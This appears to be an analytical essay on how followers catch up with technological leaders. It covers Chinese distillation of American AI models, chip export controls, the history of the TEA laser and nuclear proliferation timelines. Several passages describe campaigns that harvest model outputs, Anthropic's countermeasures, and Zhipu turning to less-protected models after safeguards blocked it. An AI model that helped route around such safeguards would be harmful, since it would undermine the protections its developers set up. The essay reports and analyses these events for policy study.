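Even a large set of good answers may not help much. Lambert points out that outputs from a particular teacher model sometimes make a student model worse, so using them well is a research problem. In February he judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. That judgment was reasonable for 150,000 exchanges, but in July DeepSeek generated about 80 times as many in two weeks.

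Anthropic says that in its own research, it found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies harvested. The company gives no figures for those gains, so outsiders can't work out how many months of progress they represent.

### Would the gap double without distillation?

The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models, according to 80,000 Hours. That would help Chinese companies about as much as having four times as many chips. Based on computing power alone, researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind, but its best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier.

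These figures fit a simple calculation, though the institute may have used a different one. 80,000 Hours puts American computing power at 16 times China's, which is four doublings. If four doublings correspond to 13 months, each corresponds to 3.25 months. Four times as many chips is two doublings, or 6.5 months, which is exactly the difference between the expected gap and the measured one.

The trouble is that distillation is only one possible explanation for the missing 6.5 months. Chinese engineers may simply use their chips better. Suppose their own methods get twice as much out of each chip as American methods do. The American advantage then shrinks from 16 times to eight:

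| Efficiency of China's own methods | Expected gap | Measured gap | Left for distillation to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as America's | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Twice as high | 9.75 months | 6.5 months | 3.25 months |
| Half as high | 16.25 months | 6.5 months | 9.75 months |

So a plausible disagreement about engineering can halve the estimate or raise it by 50%. The last column also includes anything China gains from published research, departing staff and theft, as well as any tendency of Chinese companies to train for well-known tests. The starting figure of 16 covers whole countries, although much of America's computing power is used to serve customers.

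Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to the Hindustan Times, which puts the present gap at three to six months. This implies that distillation speeds up Chinese progress by up to three to six months, compared with six and a half months in the Institute for Progress's estimate. ChinaTalk's similar guess also relied on a model of computing power, so these estimates may agree partly because they share assumptions.

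Epoch AI looked at how much compute distillation saves in known cases, and found that the savings vary widely. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's models, the distilled models needed several times less initial training to reach a given score on a science test, and at least hundreds of times less on a mathematics test. Olmo 3, whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size with six times fewer tokens. Epoch AI treats six as an upper limit on the savings from distillation, because other improvements also helped. Its guess of a several-fold saving is consistent with the Institute for Progress's factor of four.

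The history of the gap between American and Chinese models is hard to reconcile with the claim that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese development. By SCSP's reading of an Epoch AI chart, the American lead on a combined index of tests fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then grew to nine by November. Most of the narrowing happened within months of the earliest distillation that the American agencies describe, and the gap widened while the distillation continued. Other factors were also changing the pace of progress in both countries, so this history doesn't refute the estimates.

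### What Chinese laboratories do for themselves

Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that the distillation campaigns were serious but "do not fully explain" Chinese progress. He pointed to original methods in published papers:

- DeepSeek developed a cheaper version of attention, the operation by which a model relates each part of a text to the rest. Zhipu has since adopted it.
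- Moonshot designed a model that can handle texts of up to a million tokens with much less memory and compute.
- Alibaba has worked on storing a model's parameters in very few digits, which saves memory, although extreme versions make the model worse.

A company can't learn these methods by collecting a chatbot's answers. They also explain how Chinese developers might get more out of each chip.

Chan's claim that distillation doesn't fully explain Chinese progress would be true even if distillation accounted for half of what keeps China close. He and the Institute for Progress could therefore both be right, but he contradicts the American official who told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed.

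Talent is the other common explanation. More than half of the leading researchers at NeurIPS, the main AI conference, are of Chinese origin, and even Anthropic credits Chinese laboratories with "world-class talent". But many of these researchers work in the United States. Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay, and that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for price differences between the two countries.

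Epoch AI doubts that companies with little compute can make up for it with better ideas. Testing ideas takes compute too, and the biggest recent advances, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. It also doubts that copying ideas is enough, since American companies can read Chinese papers as easily as Chinese companies can read American ones. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy the results. Epoch AI finds distillation the most plausible of the three ways to keep up.

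Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, disagrees. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), he argues that copied answers mostly get a model started, and that the large gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without first training on copied answers. If Chinese companies lost access to American models, they could pay Chinese experts to write solutions, as American companies already do with their own experts. They prefer distillation because it is far cheaper and easier.

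Beren convinces me that Chinese progress would continue, but I am much less convinced that it would continue at the same speed. Experts cost money, and letting a weak model search for its own solutions takes compute, which is Chinese companies' scarcest resource. A method they could do without may still save them several months. Fedasiuk, who also credits DeepSeek and Moonshot with serious research, expects stopping the campaigns to "slow, not stop" Chinese progress.

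### Closing the tap

Anthropic now looks for patterns that distinguish distillation from ordinary use, bans accounts by organisation rather than one at a time, and shares warning signs with other companies. Claude also gives customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the original, which should make the remaining data less useful for training. Anthropic has also begun charging for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation.

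Anthropic says these measures have cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%, according to the Hindustan Times, but that they may not work for long. The measures may cost it about 5 to 7% of its revenue. Its willingness to risk that much is some evidence that it believes its own accusations and thinks the problem matters.

Even after the fall in data, Chinese companies could still have enough for distillation. Five of them had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. A 90% reduction would leave 18 million over the same period, and a 99% reduction would leave 1.8 million, more than twice the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 into its smaller models. Anthropic can also count only the campaigns it detects, so it can't distinguish a campaign it misses from one that has stopped.

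Stronger protection at one company may simply send distillers to another. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees then turned to an older Claude model and a rival American company's best model because they thought those models were less protected.

The American agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful. A customer suspected by mistake could get poor answers and might never find out why.

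The government has also threatened penalties. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that sanctions "will be on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft. But officials don't want to ban the technique. LawAI notes that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. Lambert thinks it is nearly impossible to stop distillation completely as long as companies sell access to their best models.

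### ByteDance chooses to fall behind

In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, told his staff that the company would not use distillation to improve its models. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese technology blog LatePost, quoted in the Hindustan Times, he reasoned that distillation would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap, but "it will be difficult to truly surpass". Zhang acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind because of the decision. The company has plenty of other revenue, so it can afford to offer a worse model for a while.

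If distillation contributed almost nothing, giving it up would make almost no difference. Zhang evidently thinks the difference is real, and he has access to internal results that American analysts lack. But his comments reached the public second-hand, and a company that was falling behind for other reasons would find this a flattering explanation. Neither Anthropic nor the American agencies had named ByteDance among the distillers.

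Others in China share his worry about permanent second place. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained an Alibaba model on o1's answers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work. If enough companies follow ByteDance, American countermeasures could eventually produce rivals that depend less on American models, even if those rivals start further behind.

### What later Chinese releases should look like

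If the Institute for Progress is right and the countermeasures hold, the gap should eventually grow from about six and a half months to about 13. If Chinese progress fell to half the American pace in September 2026, the gap would grow by half a month every month, reaching nine and a half months in March 2027 and 13 in October 2027. The slowdown might start later, because Chinese companies can keep using the data they have already collected and distil one another's models.

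A single disappointing Chinese model would therefore be weak evidence, especially since the gap between American and Chinese models has varied widely in Epoch AI's data. If the gap is still around six months at the end of 2027, either Beren is right or the countermeasures have failed, and only such a failure would show up in the American companies' records.

Comparing skills should be more informative. Distillers mainly wanted Claude's ability to write software and use other programs over many steps. If Chinese models depended on Claude, they should fall behind most in those skills and least in mathematics, where a developer can check answers automatically and train its model without Claude.

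If distillation matters as much as the estimates suggest, ByteDance should have started to fall behind Alibaba and Moonshot after July, and the gap should shrink once those two lose access to Claude. Comparing the three companies also helps separate the effect of losing access from that of the further restrictions on chip sales to China that Washington announced on 16 November, because a chip shortage should slow all three, while losing Claude should slow only the ones that were copying it.

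## What can a follower not copy?

Followers can't get practical skill from documents alone, and documents can't replace a plutonium reactor or a building full of advanced chips. A lack of skill has usually delayed followers by months or a few years. A lack of materials and equipment can delay them longer, but only while nobody will sell or rent them what they need and they can't make it themselves.

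### Seven laboratories try to build a laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. People called it the TEA laser, short for "transversely excited atmospheric". It was fairly small and inexpensive, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

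In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how other laboratories learned to build a TEA laser. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already knew how to build one, or had hired someone who had worked there. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is always "enough to show that you've done it", but never enough for anyone else to do it.

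Laboratories deliberately held back some of what they knew about their lasers. They answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. The builders also didn't fully understand their own lasers. One laboratory's laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that people thought unimportant at the time, and a Canadian visitor noticed this only because of his previous experience.

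The electrodes caused even more trouble. The laboratory that supplied the design gave its followers equations for the shape and left them with the impression that they had to machine it very precisely, which one laboratory never managed to do. But another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins thought that sharing this information would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

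He avoided saying it was impossible to build the laser from papers, since someone might reinvent it without reading anything. A British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more complicated version. Written instructions also improved. One later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but the American university group that set out to follow it first telephoned the people who wrote it, then decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

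Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how little energy a vibrating crystal loses. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least part of that delay to tacit knowledge that the Western groups lacked.

### Could a country forget how to build a bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if nuclear weapons designers stopped working and trained no successors, much of their skill would disappear with them. A country that later wanted a bomb would have to reinvent part of it, even if it had the old drawings.

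MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* reports at length on interviews with nuclear weapons designers at Los Alamos and Livermore. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but one said these explained 95% of the physics at best and sometimes only half. They thought a prediction was good if it came within 25% of a bomb's actual power. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but failed because the subject was "too dynamic". A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By one estimate, the United States had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s.

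The Manhattan Project had also found that knowing the physics wasn't enough to build a bomb. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that about six physicists could probably solve the theoretical problems of designing one. By 1945 Los Alamos had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

Later programmes had similar trouble even with a design to copy. American officials say that China gave Pakistan a detailed, tested design, yet Pakistan reportedly needed several years to master part of it. Iraq bought specialised equipment and computer programs abroad and searched the published literature thoroughly, but it still had no finished design in 1991, after about 15 years. Its main weakness was a lack of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed its best chance of obtaining plutonium.

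Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to exaggerate their need for constant practice. But MacKenzie reports that the minority who favoured a ban agreed with the others about the importance of judgement.

A more serious problem is that almost every country had to produce its own fissile material while it was designing the bomb. MacKenzie concedes that nobody can know how long the design would have taken if the material had been ready from the start. Wherever producing the material took longer than designing the bomb, the missing skill caused no delay. Every country's first test also seems to have worked, which weakens the argument. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, failed in its first two tests despite full access to Los Alamos's documents, but it had deliberately tried something different.

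Crude weapons take less judgement to design. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had mostly worked on compact, sophisticated weapons, in which a small error can ruin the result. Larger and simpler weapons tolerate bigger errors, and the three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment produced a credible design on paper without any secret information. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos weapons designer, argued in the 1970s that anyone who obtained the fissile material could make a crude bomb with ordinary equipment. He later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, which stressed how many kinds of experience the work would take.

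In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that someone prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. A lack of material may therefore be the main obstacle for a follower that wants only one simple bomb.

The skill is less fragile than it may sound. After the United States stopped full nuclear tests, its laboratories trained a new generation with supercomputers and smaller experiments, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. The laboratories' senior managers still say that the weapons' reliability ultimately depends on expert judgement.

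### Reactors and chips

Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of the things a country needs for a nuclear weapon: fissile material, scientists, processing plants, money, and institutions that can manage a huge construction project.

At the peak of construction, 45,000 people were building the plutonium reactors at Hanford, 15 times as many as the technical staff at Los Alamos. China's bomb took several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants with basic training in finding and refining uranium. The scale alone discouraged some governments. Many people in France thought only a superpower could afford a bomb, until Britain tested one in 1952.

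Tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle in AI than in manufacturing, because a copied program runs exactly as the original does, whereas two machined parts are never quite identical. Epoch AI notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. But the team could not have copied the computing power needed to train a frontier language model.

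The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, or 94% of the two countries' combined total. It also makes about 50 times as much as China does, according to 80,000 Hours.

80,000 Hours credits its figure of 13 months, the lag that compute alone would predict, only to "researchers", without naming them.

Export controls explain only part of the difference in compute. Chan told Congress that Chinese laboratories are also short of capital. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

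### Uranium, patents and secrecy

First movers have often tried to make followers' work harder again. In the 1940s the United States and Britain tried to control the supply of uranium, and American troops removed a large stock from Germany. By Kurchatov's estimate, they might have delayed the Soviet bomb by about a year if they had also reached the uranium that Soviet teams took home.

The United States couldn't have removed the uranium ore that was still in the ground, and Soviet mining ended the Soviet shortage while American intelligence still believed it continued. A first mover that overestimates its barrier may be less prepared for a rival than one that never built a barrier.

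Patents seem to have delayed the TEA laser's followers very little. Two of the North American laboratories sold patent rights to Canadian firms but continued to publish papers and receive visitors. The firms then sold finished lasers, and one British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own. The sale of patent rights therefore helped that laboratory get a laser it lacked the skill to build.

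AI companies use contracts for a similar purpose. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. But the scale of this practice, known as distillation, even after technical countermeasures suggests that contract terms alone don't stop it.

Secrecy works better against some rivals than others. The Canadian laboratory had its first TEA laser working in early 1968, but the government kept it classified for two years. Most British scientists first heard of it from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970, so secrecy may have delayed some of them by up to two years. It can't have done as much to delay the two laboratories that were only six months behind.

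When the United States ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, the British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos had already left their written records there. They compiled a manual from memory, hoping it would spare them "all the laborious Los Alamos work", but they still had to do most of that work. They had to repeat experiments whose numerical results they had left behind, and they had never learned some of the practical work, such as how to make containers for molten plutonium. In 1944 British officials had planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for both reactors and weapons. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff.

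American secrecy surely added to this work, but nobody can say by how many months. Britain also had less money to produce plutonium, and other parts of its government were reluctant to release skilled staff.

### Controls on chips

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have stopped it from selling them to China. In October 2022 the United States added controls on advanced AI chips, and in December 2024 it added controls on the very fast memory those chips need.

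Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) describes broader restrictions that the Biden administration announced in January 2025. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, called them "unprecedented and misguided". The government never enforced them, and in January 2026 it approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, to China.

Chinese companies have found several ways around the controls. 80,000 Hours reports that this year they bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and design graphics cards, which fall just below the legal limits. Others smuggled chips, in one case after replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China.

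When the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. But a Chinese company could still use the chips without importing them. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data, which could have taken months to send over the internet. They planned to train their model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with the trained model.

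On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this route. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the 300 servers in Malaysia held eight chips each, as is common, they would have about three times the limit. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for some American companies.

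Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that rented chips abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. A rough calculation, which again counts 3.25 months of lag for each doubling of the American advantage, shows how much time the new rule could cost China:

| | American compute relative to China's | Lag that compute alone would predict |
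|---|---|---|
| At present | 16 times | 13 months |
| China loses its rented chips (a quarter of its total) | 21 times | 14 months |
| China loses all its American chips (two-thirds of its total) | 48 times | 18 months |

Even a perfectly enforced ban on renting would then set China back by only about a month. The two-thirds figure is 80,000 Hours' forecast for the end of 2027, and no rule could take away the chips already in China, so the 18 months is an extreme case. The calculation also treats all chips as equal. Rented chips are often the best ones a Chinese company can get, so losing them could hurt its largest training runs more than their share of the total suggests.

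No one has measured how long the controls have delayed Chinese AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argues that China has shown it can close the gap quickly even if American companies pull ahead again. That doesn't show the controls have failed, because without them the gap might have closed sooner or never opened.

The controls have also given China a reason to make its own chips. After Washington approved sales of the H200, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying it to protect the domestic chip industry. But Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest. Epoch AI thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but that China's chances of catching up in chip production improve after that.

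### When an open secret still takes years

A follower can know exactly what the leader did and still need years if its own people have never done anything similar. The British laboratories that struggled with the TEA laser were physics laboratories with much of the necessary equipment, so most of their problems took months to solve. Iraq, by contrast, had to build up several kinds of expertise at once. The modern fighter aircraft that Gilli and Gilli studied also need whole industries of experienced engineers.

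A shortage of a physical input delays a follower for years only if buying, renting, smuggling, mining and manufacturing it domestically all fail or take a long time. The Soviet Union overcame its uranium shortage within a few years because it had its own ore. China can't yet produce enough advanced chips or memory, but it can still get American chips, and distillation lets it do more with them.

Followers in AI also have to catch up with models that keep improving. The Soviet Union could catch up in 1949 with an atomic bomb of the 1945 type, because it was still a formidable weapon. A language model that only matches the best of four years ago is of little use in a race, and a company that is always short of compute may stay behind however much it learns. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that methods leak too easily to keep the United States and China far apart, and that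 compute also limits how fast researchers can improve those methods.

By the calculation above, though, losing every American chip would still leave China only about a year and a half behind. For compute to keep a follower several years behind, the leader's advantage would probably have to compound. Epoch AI describes one way this could happen. Companies with more compute can run more copies of their best models to speed up their own research, which could widen the gap even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

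## How quickly did followers catch up in industry and in nuclear weapons?

Industrial followers have often needed only a few years to copy a new product, at about two-thirds of the original cost. Nuclear followers got the bomb four to 64 years after the United States, and the governments that started latest generally took the longest to develop it.

### What copying costs a company

In 1981 the economists Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner compared the cost of inventing 48 new products with the cost of imitating them. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as innovation and took about 70% as long. If a product took its inventor three years and $10 million, a typical imitator would need about 25 months and $6.5 million.

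How far an imitator lags also depends on when it starts. Mansfield reported in 1985, using data from 100 American firms, that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

Suppose the inventor of the three-year product decides to develop it in month 0 and starts selling it in month 36. An imitator that waits for the launch finishes in month 61, 25 months behind. If it hears of the decision in month 15 and starts at once, it finishes in month 40, only four months behind. The four-month gap is probably too short, because an imitator can't take apart a product that doesn't exist yet.

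The 30% saving in time compares the imitator with the inventor, so it doesn't measure how much sooner the imitator finished than it would have working alone.

A newer study, *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, uses citations to measure how long ideas take to spread. The most common delay between one firm's scientific paper and another firm's citation of it averaged 3.3 years. For the same companies' technology, the figure was 4.8 years. These delays are longer than Mansfield's, but they include the time a firm needs to do and publish its own research. A rival could therefore hear of an idea within a year and still take three or four more to build on it.

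### Competitors arrive sooner than they used to

*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured how long competitors took to begin entering the market after the commercial introduction of 46 major new products in the United States. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

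Competitors arrived much sooner, but easier copying is only one possible reason. A bigger market or cheaper capital also attracts rivals sooner. The study records when competitors entered the market, but their products may have been much worse than the original for years afterward.

### The copies that never appeared

Most of these studies probably make followers look faster than they are, because failed imitations leave few records. If ten companies try to copy a product, six might succeed after three years and four might give up. A study of the copies on sale would report an imitation time of three years but omit the four failures, which would matter to another company deciding whether to try.

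Products that nobody copied may also be missing. This matters most for recent products, since a study published in 2001 could follow a 1986 product for only 15 years. If Agarwal and Gort included only products that had attracted competitors, they would have missed recent products whose first rival had not yet appeared. I doubt this explains much of the fall, because they could still have seen delays of ten or 15 years, and the average was 3.4 years.

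First movers can also be missing from the data. *Pioneer Advantage* used historical sources to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories, because earlier research had left out companies that didn't survive. Almost half of the pioneers had failed, and the companies that became early market leaders had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. A researcher who mistakes such a leader for the first mover starts counting an average of 13 years too late, and so underestimates how long later followers took to catch up.

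### The nuclear record

Nuclear weapons make a better sample in one respect, since so few governments have tried to build them that historians can count the failures. Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, a book published in 2012, lists 17 governments that made a firm decision to get the bomb. Ten of them succeeded. The dates in this table come from his chart:

| Country | Decision | First weapon | Years of work | Years after the first American bomb | Some of the outside help |
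|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | | British scientists |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 | Spies in the Manhattan Project, German uranium and scientists |
| Britain | 1946 | 1952 | 6 | 7 | Its scientists' experience at Los Alamos |
| France | 1954 | 1960 | 6 | 15 | French scientists' experience of wartime work in Canada |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 19 | The Soviet Union, until 1960 |
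| Israel | 1958 | 1973 | 15 | 28 | A French reactor |
| India | 1964 | 1974 | 10 | 29 | A Canadian reactor |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 1990 | 18 | 45 | Centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, reportedly a Chinese bomb design |
| South Africa | 1974 | 1979 | 5 | 34 | An American research reactor |
| North Korea | 1980 | 2009 | 29 | 64 | Training in the Soviet Union |

Some of these dates are debatable. Hymans starts the Soviet project with Stalin's crash programme of 1945, so he leaves out the smaller one that began during the war. For Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, the date is an estimate of when they had a usable weapon rather than a test date. North Korea tried to test a bomb in 2006, but Hymans counts that attempt as a failure.

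The number of years between the first American bomb and a follower's first bomb is a poor guide to how hard it was to follow. France finished 15 years after the United States, but it spent the first nine of those years without having decided to build a bomb. The table also cannot show how long a follower would need without help, because every follower in it had some.

Only five countries have tested two-stage hydrogen bombs beyond serious dispute. (Outsiders still argue about the claims of India and North Korea.)

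| Country | First two-stage test | Years after the American one | Years after its own first atomic bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1952 | | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1955 | 3 | 6 |
| Britain | 1957 | 5 | 5 |
| China | 1967 | 15 | 3 |
| France | 1968 | 16 | 8 |

China tested a hydrogen bomb three years after its first atomic bomb, while France took eight. Both countries had known since the 1950s that a hydrogen bomb would work, so proof of feasibility can't explain the difference.

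### Later projects took longer

Hymans found that later nuclear projects took longer and succeeded less often than earlier ones, the opposite of what we would expect if each success made the next one easier. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, after an average of about seven years. Of the ten that began in 1970 or later, only three succeeded, after an average of about 17 years. Six governments gave up or lost their projects, and Iran's outcome was still open when he wrote.

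The later average is based on only three successes, which took from five years (South Africa) to 29 years (North Korea). Without North Korea, the average falls to 11.5 years. But the drop in the success rate, from seven out of seven to three out of ten, doesn't depend on how long North Korea took.

Hymans considers several explanations and rejects them as the main cause:

- The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 brought in international inspections, but these were feeble until the early 1990s. Inspectors and Western intelligence services missed Iraq's huge project until the end of the 1991 Gulf War.
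- Lack of money doesn't fit either. Iraq spent about a billion dollars and failed, and the countries that failed had a higher average income per person than those that succeeded.
- Most of the later governments had already run a research reactor for years before they decided to build a bomb, which the first three nuclear powers had not.

Hymans's own explanation is management. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, a 2013 essay, he argues that bomb projects work when scientists and engineers can make technical decisions themselves. Leaders find it hard to interfere in states with strong, rule-bound bureaucracies. In states run by a "big man", they interfere easily, and they do it most when they badly want the bomb. Most early projects were in states with strong bureaucracies, while most later ones were not.

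China is only an apparent exception. Mao's government interfered in almost everything, but General Nie Rongzhen, who led the bomb project, protected his experts and valued their skill above their political reliability. They finished three years ahead of schedule. Hymans argues that if they had only finished on time, the Cultural Revolution would have begun before the bomb was ready and probably stopped the project for a decade.

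Libya shows how little a badly run project can gain from a first mover's technology. It bought a complete kit for an industrial enrichment plant from the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who had taken centrifuge secrets from his employer in the Netherlands. The network also supplied bomb blueprints. When international inspectors came to remove the equipment, they found much of it still in packing crates.

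### Is management the right explanation?

*Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) praises Hymans's book but questions parts of its theory. Matthew Fuhrmann notes that the Soviet Union was a "big man" state by Hymans's definition, yet ran the second-fastest nuclear weapons project in history. Hymans replies that Soviet leaders respected their scientists' autonomy. That fits his claim about management but weakens his claim that a country's institutions determine how it manages a project. Fuhrmann also thinks Hymans dismisses political will too quickly, since the United States built its bomb during a world war.

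According to Gaurav Kampani's review of the evidence, Saddam Hussein largely left Iraq's nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. Kampani puts much of the blame on the scientist in charge, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who kept his teams from talking to one another. Jafar also insisted on his own variation of a uranium-separation method instead of using the proven American design. Iraq's industry was weak too. But the same government succeeded with ballistic missiles and chemical weapons, which counts against explaining the nuclear failure by its institutions alone.

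Hymans's averages also reflect a selection effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a well-run state would have needed seven years to build a bomb in 1950 and five in 1980, while a badly run one would have needed 25 and then 17. If only well-run states try in 1950 and only badly run ones try in 1980, the average rises from seven years to 17, even though the task became easier for both. The kind of state trying to build a bomb did change, and Hymans's own explanation relies on that change. His finding is strong evidence against the prediction that late starters will get a bomb quickly, but much weaker evidence that they gained nothing from earlier successes.

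### Small teams and gas centrifuges

Fissile material became easier to produce. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 moves outwards and the fissile uranium-235 can be drawn off. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied the history of centrifuge development in about 20 countries and concluded that nearly any state could now build the basic 1960s type without foreign help or export-controlled parts.

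Later enrichment plants could be far smaller than the early ones. An early American plant used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year, according to an article by Kemp quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

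Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 of the countries Kemp studied acquired centrifuges with "a minimum of technical and human resources". Jenkins gives a slightly different count in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, reporting that 13 of 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, adds that export controls still make the work harder, because a state that has to develop its own centrifuges must find and fix its own mistakes.

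According to Kemp, the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, when the bomb projects Hymans studied began to slow down. Both can be right, partly because they studied different achievements. A centrifuge is one step towards a bomb, and a state that has one must still run thousands of hours of enrichment, design a weapon and make it work. They also studied different countries. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but never built a bomb, so Kemp counts them as successes, but they aren't on Hymans's list. Many of the states best able to build a bomb after 1970 chose not to, so the later projects Hymans studied were in less capable states as a group.

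Kemp and Hymans agree about Libya. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that the hard part now is knowing how to run a research and development programme, and that political and bureaucratic weaknesses seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. But he expects such weaknesses to stop only a small subset of future governments, whereas Hymans expects them to slow or defeat most projects in developing countries.

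Kemp's results also suggest that the first mover was not responsible for every barrier that fell. The United States made its wartime uranium by other methods. Much of the later improvement came from ordinary progress in engineering, as tools that were state of the art in the 1950s became common in factories around the world. A government that started a bomb project in 1980 could draw on 35 years of such progress as well as American secrets.

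## How far behind the AI frontier are followers, and how is that measured?

By most measurements, the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. On tests with secret questions, the lag may be closer to eight or ten months. Analysts get different numbers partly because they test different skills and define catching up differently.

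### A gap in score and a gap in time

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. scaling01 explains the statistics behind it. Each test has a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which is how steeply scores rise with ability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI estimates every model's ability and every test's difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best predict the known results. This lets it compare models that haven't taken the same tests. On an imaginary test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 would score 50%, and one with an ability of 158 would score 69%.

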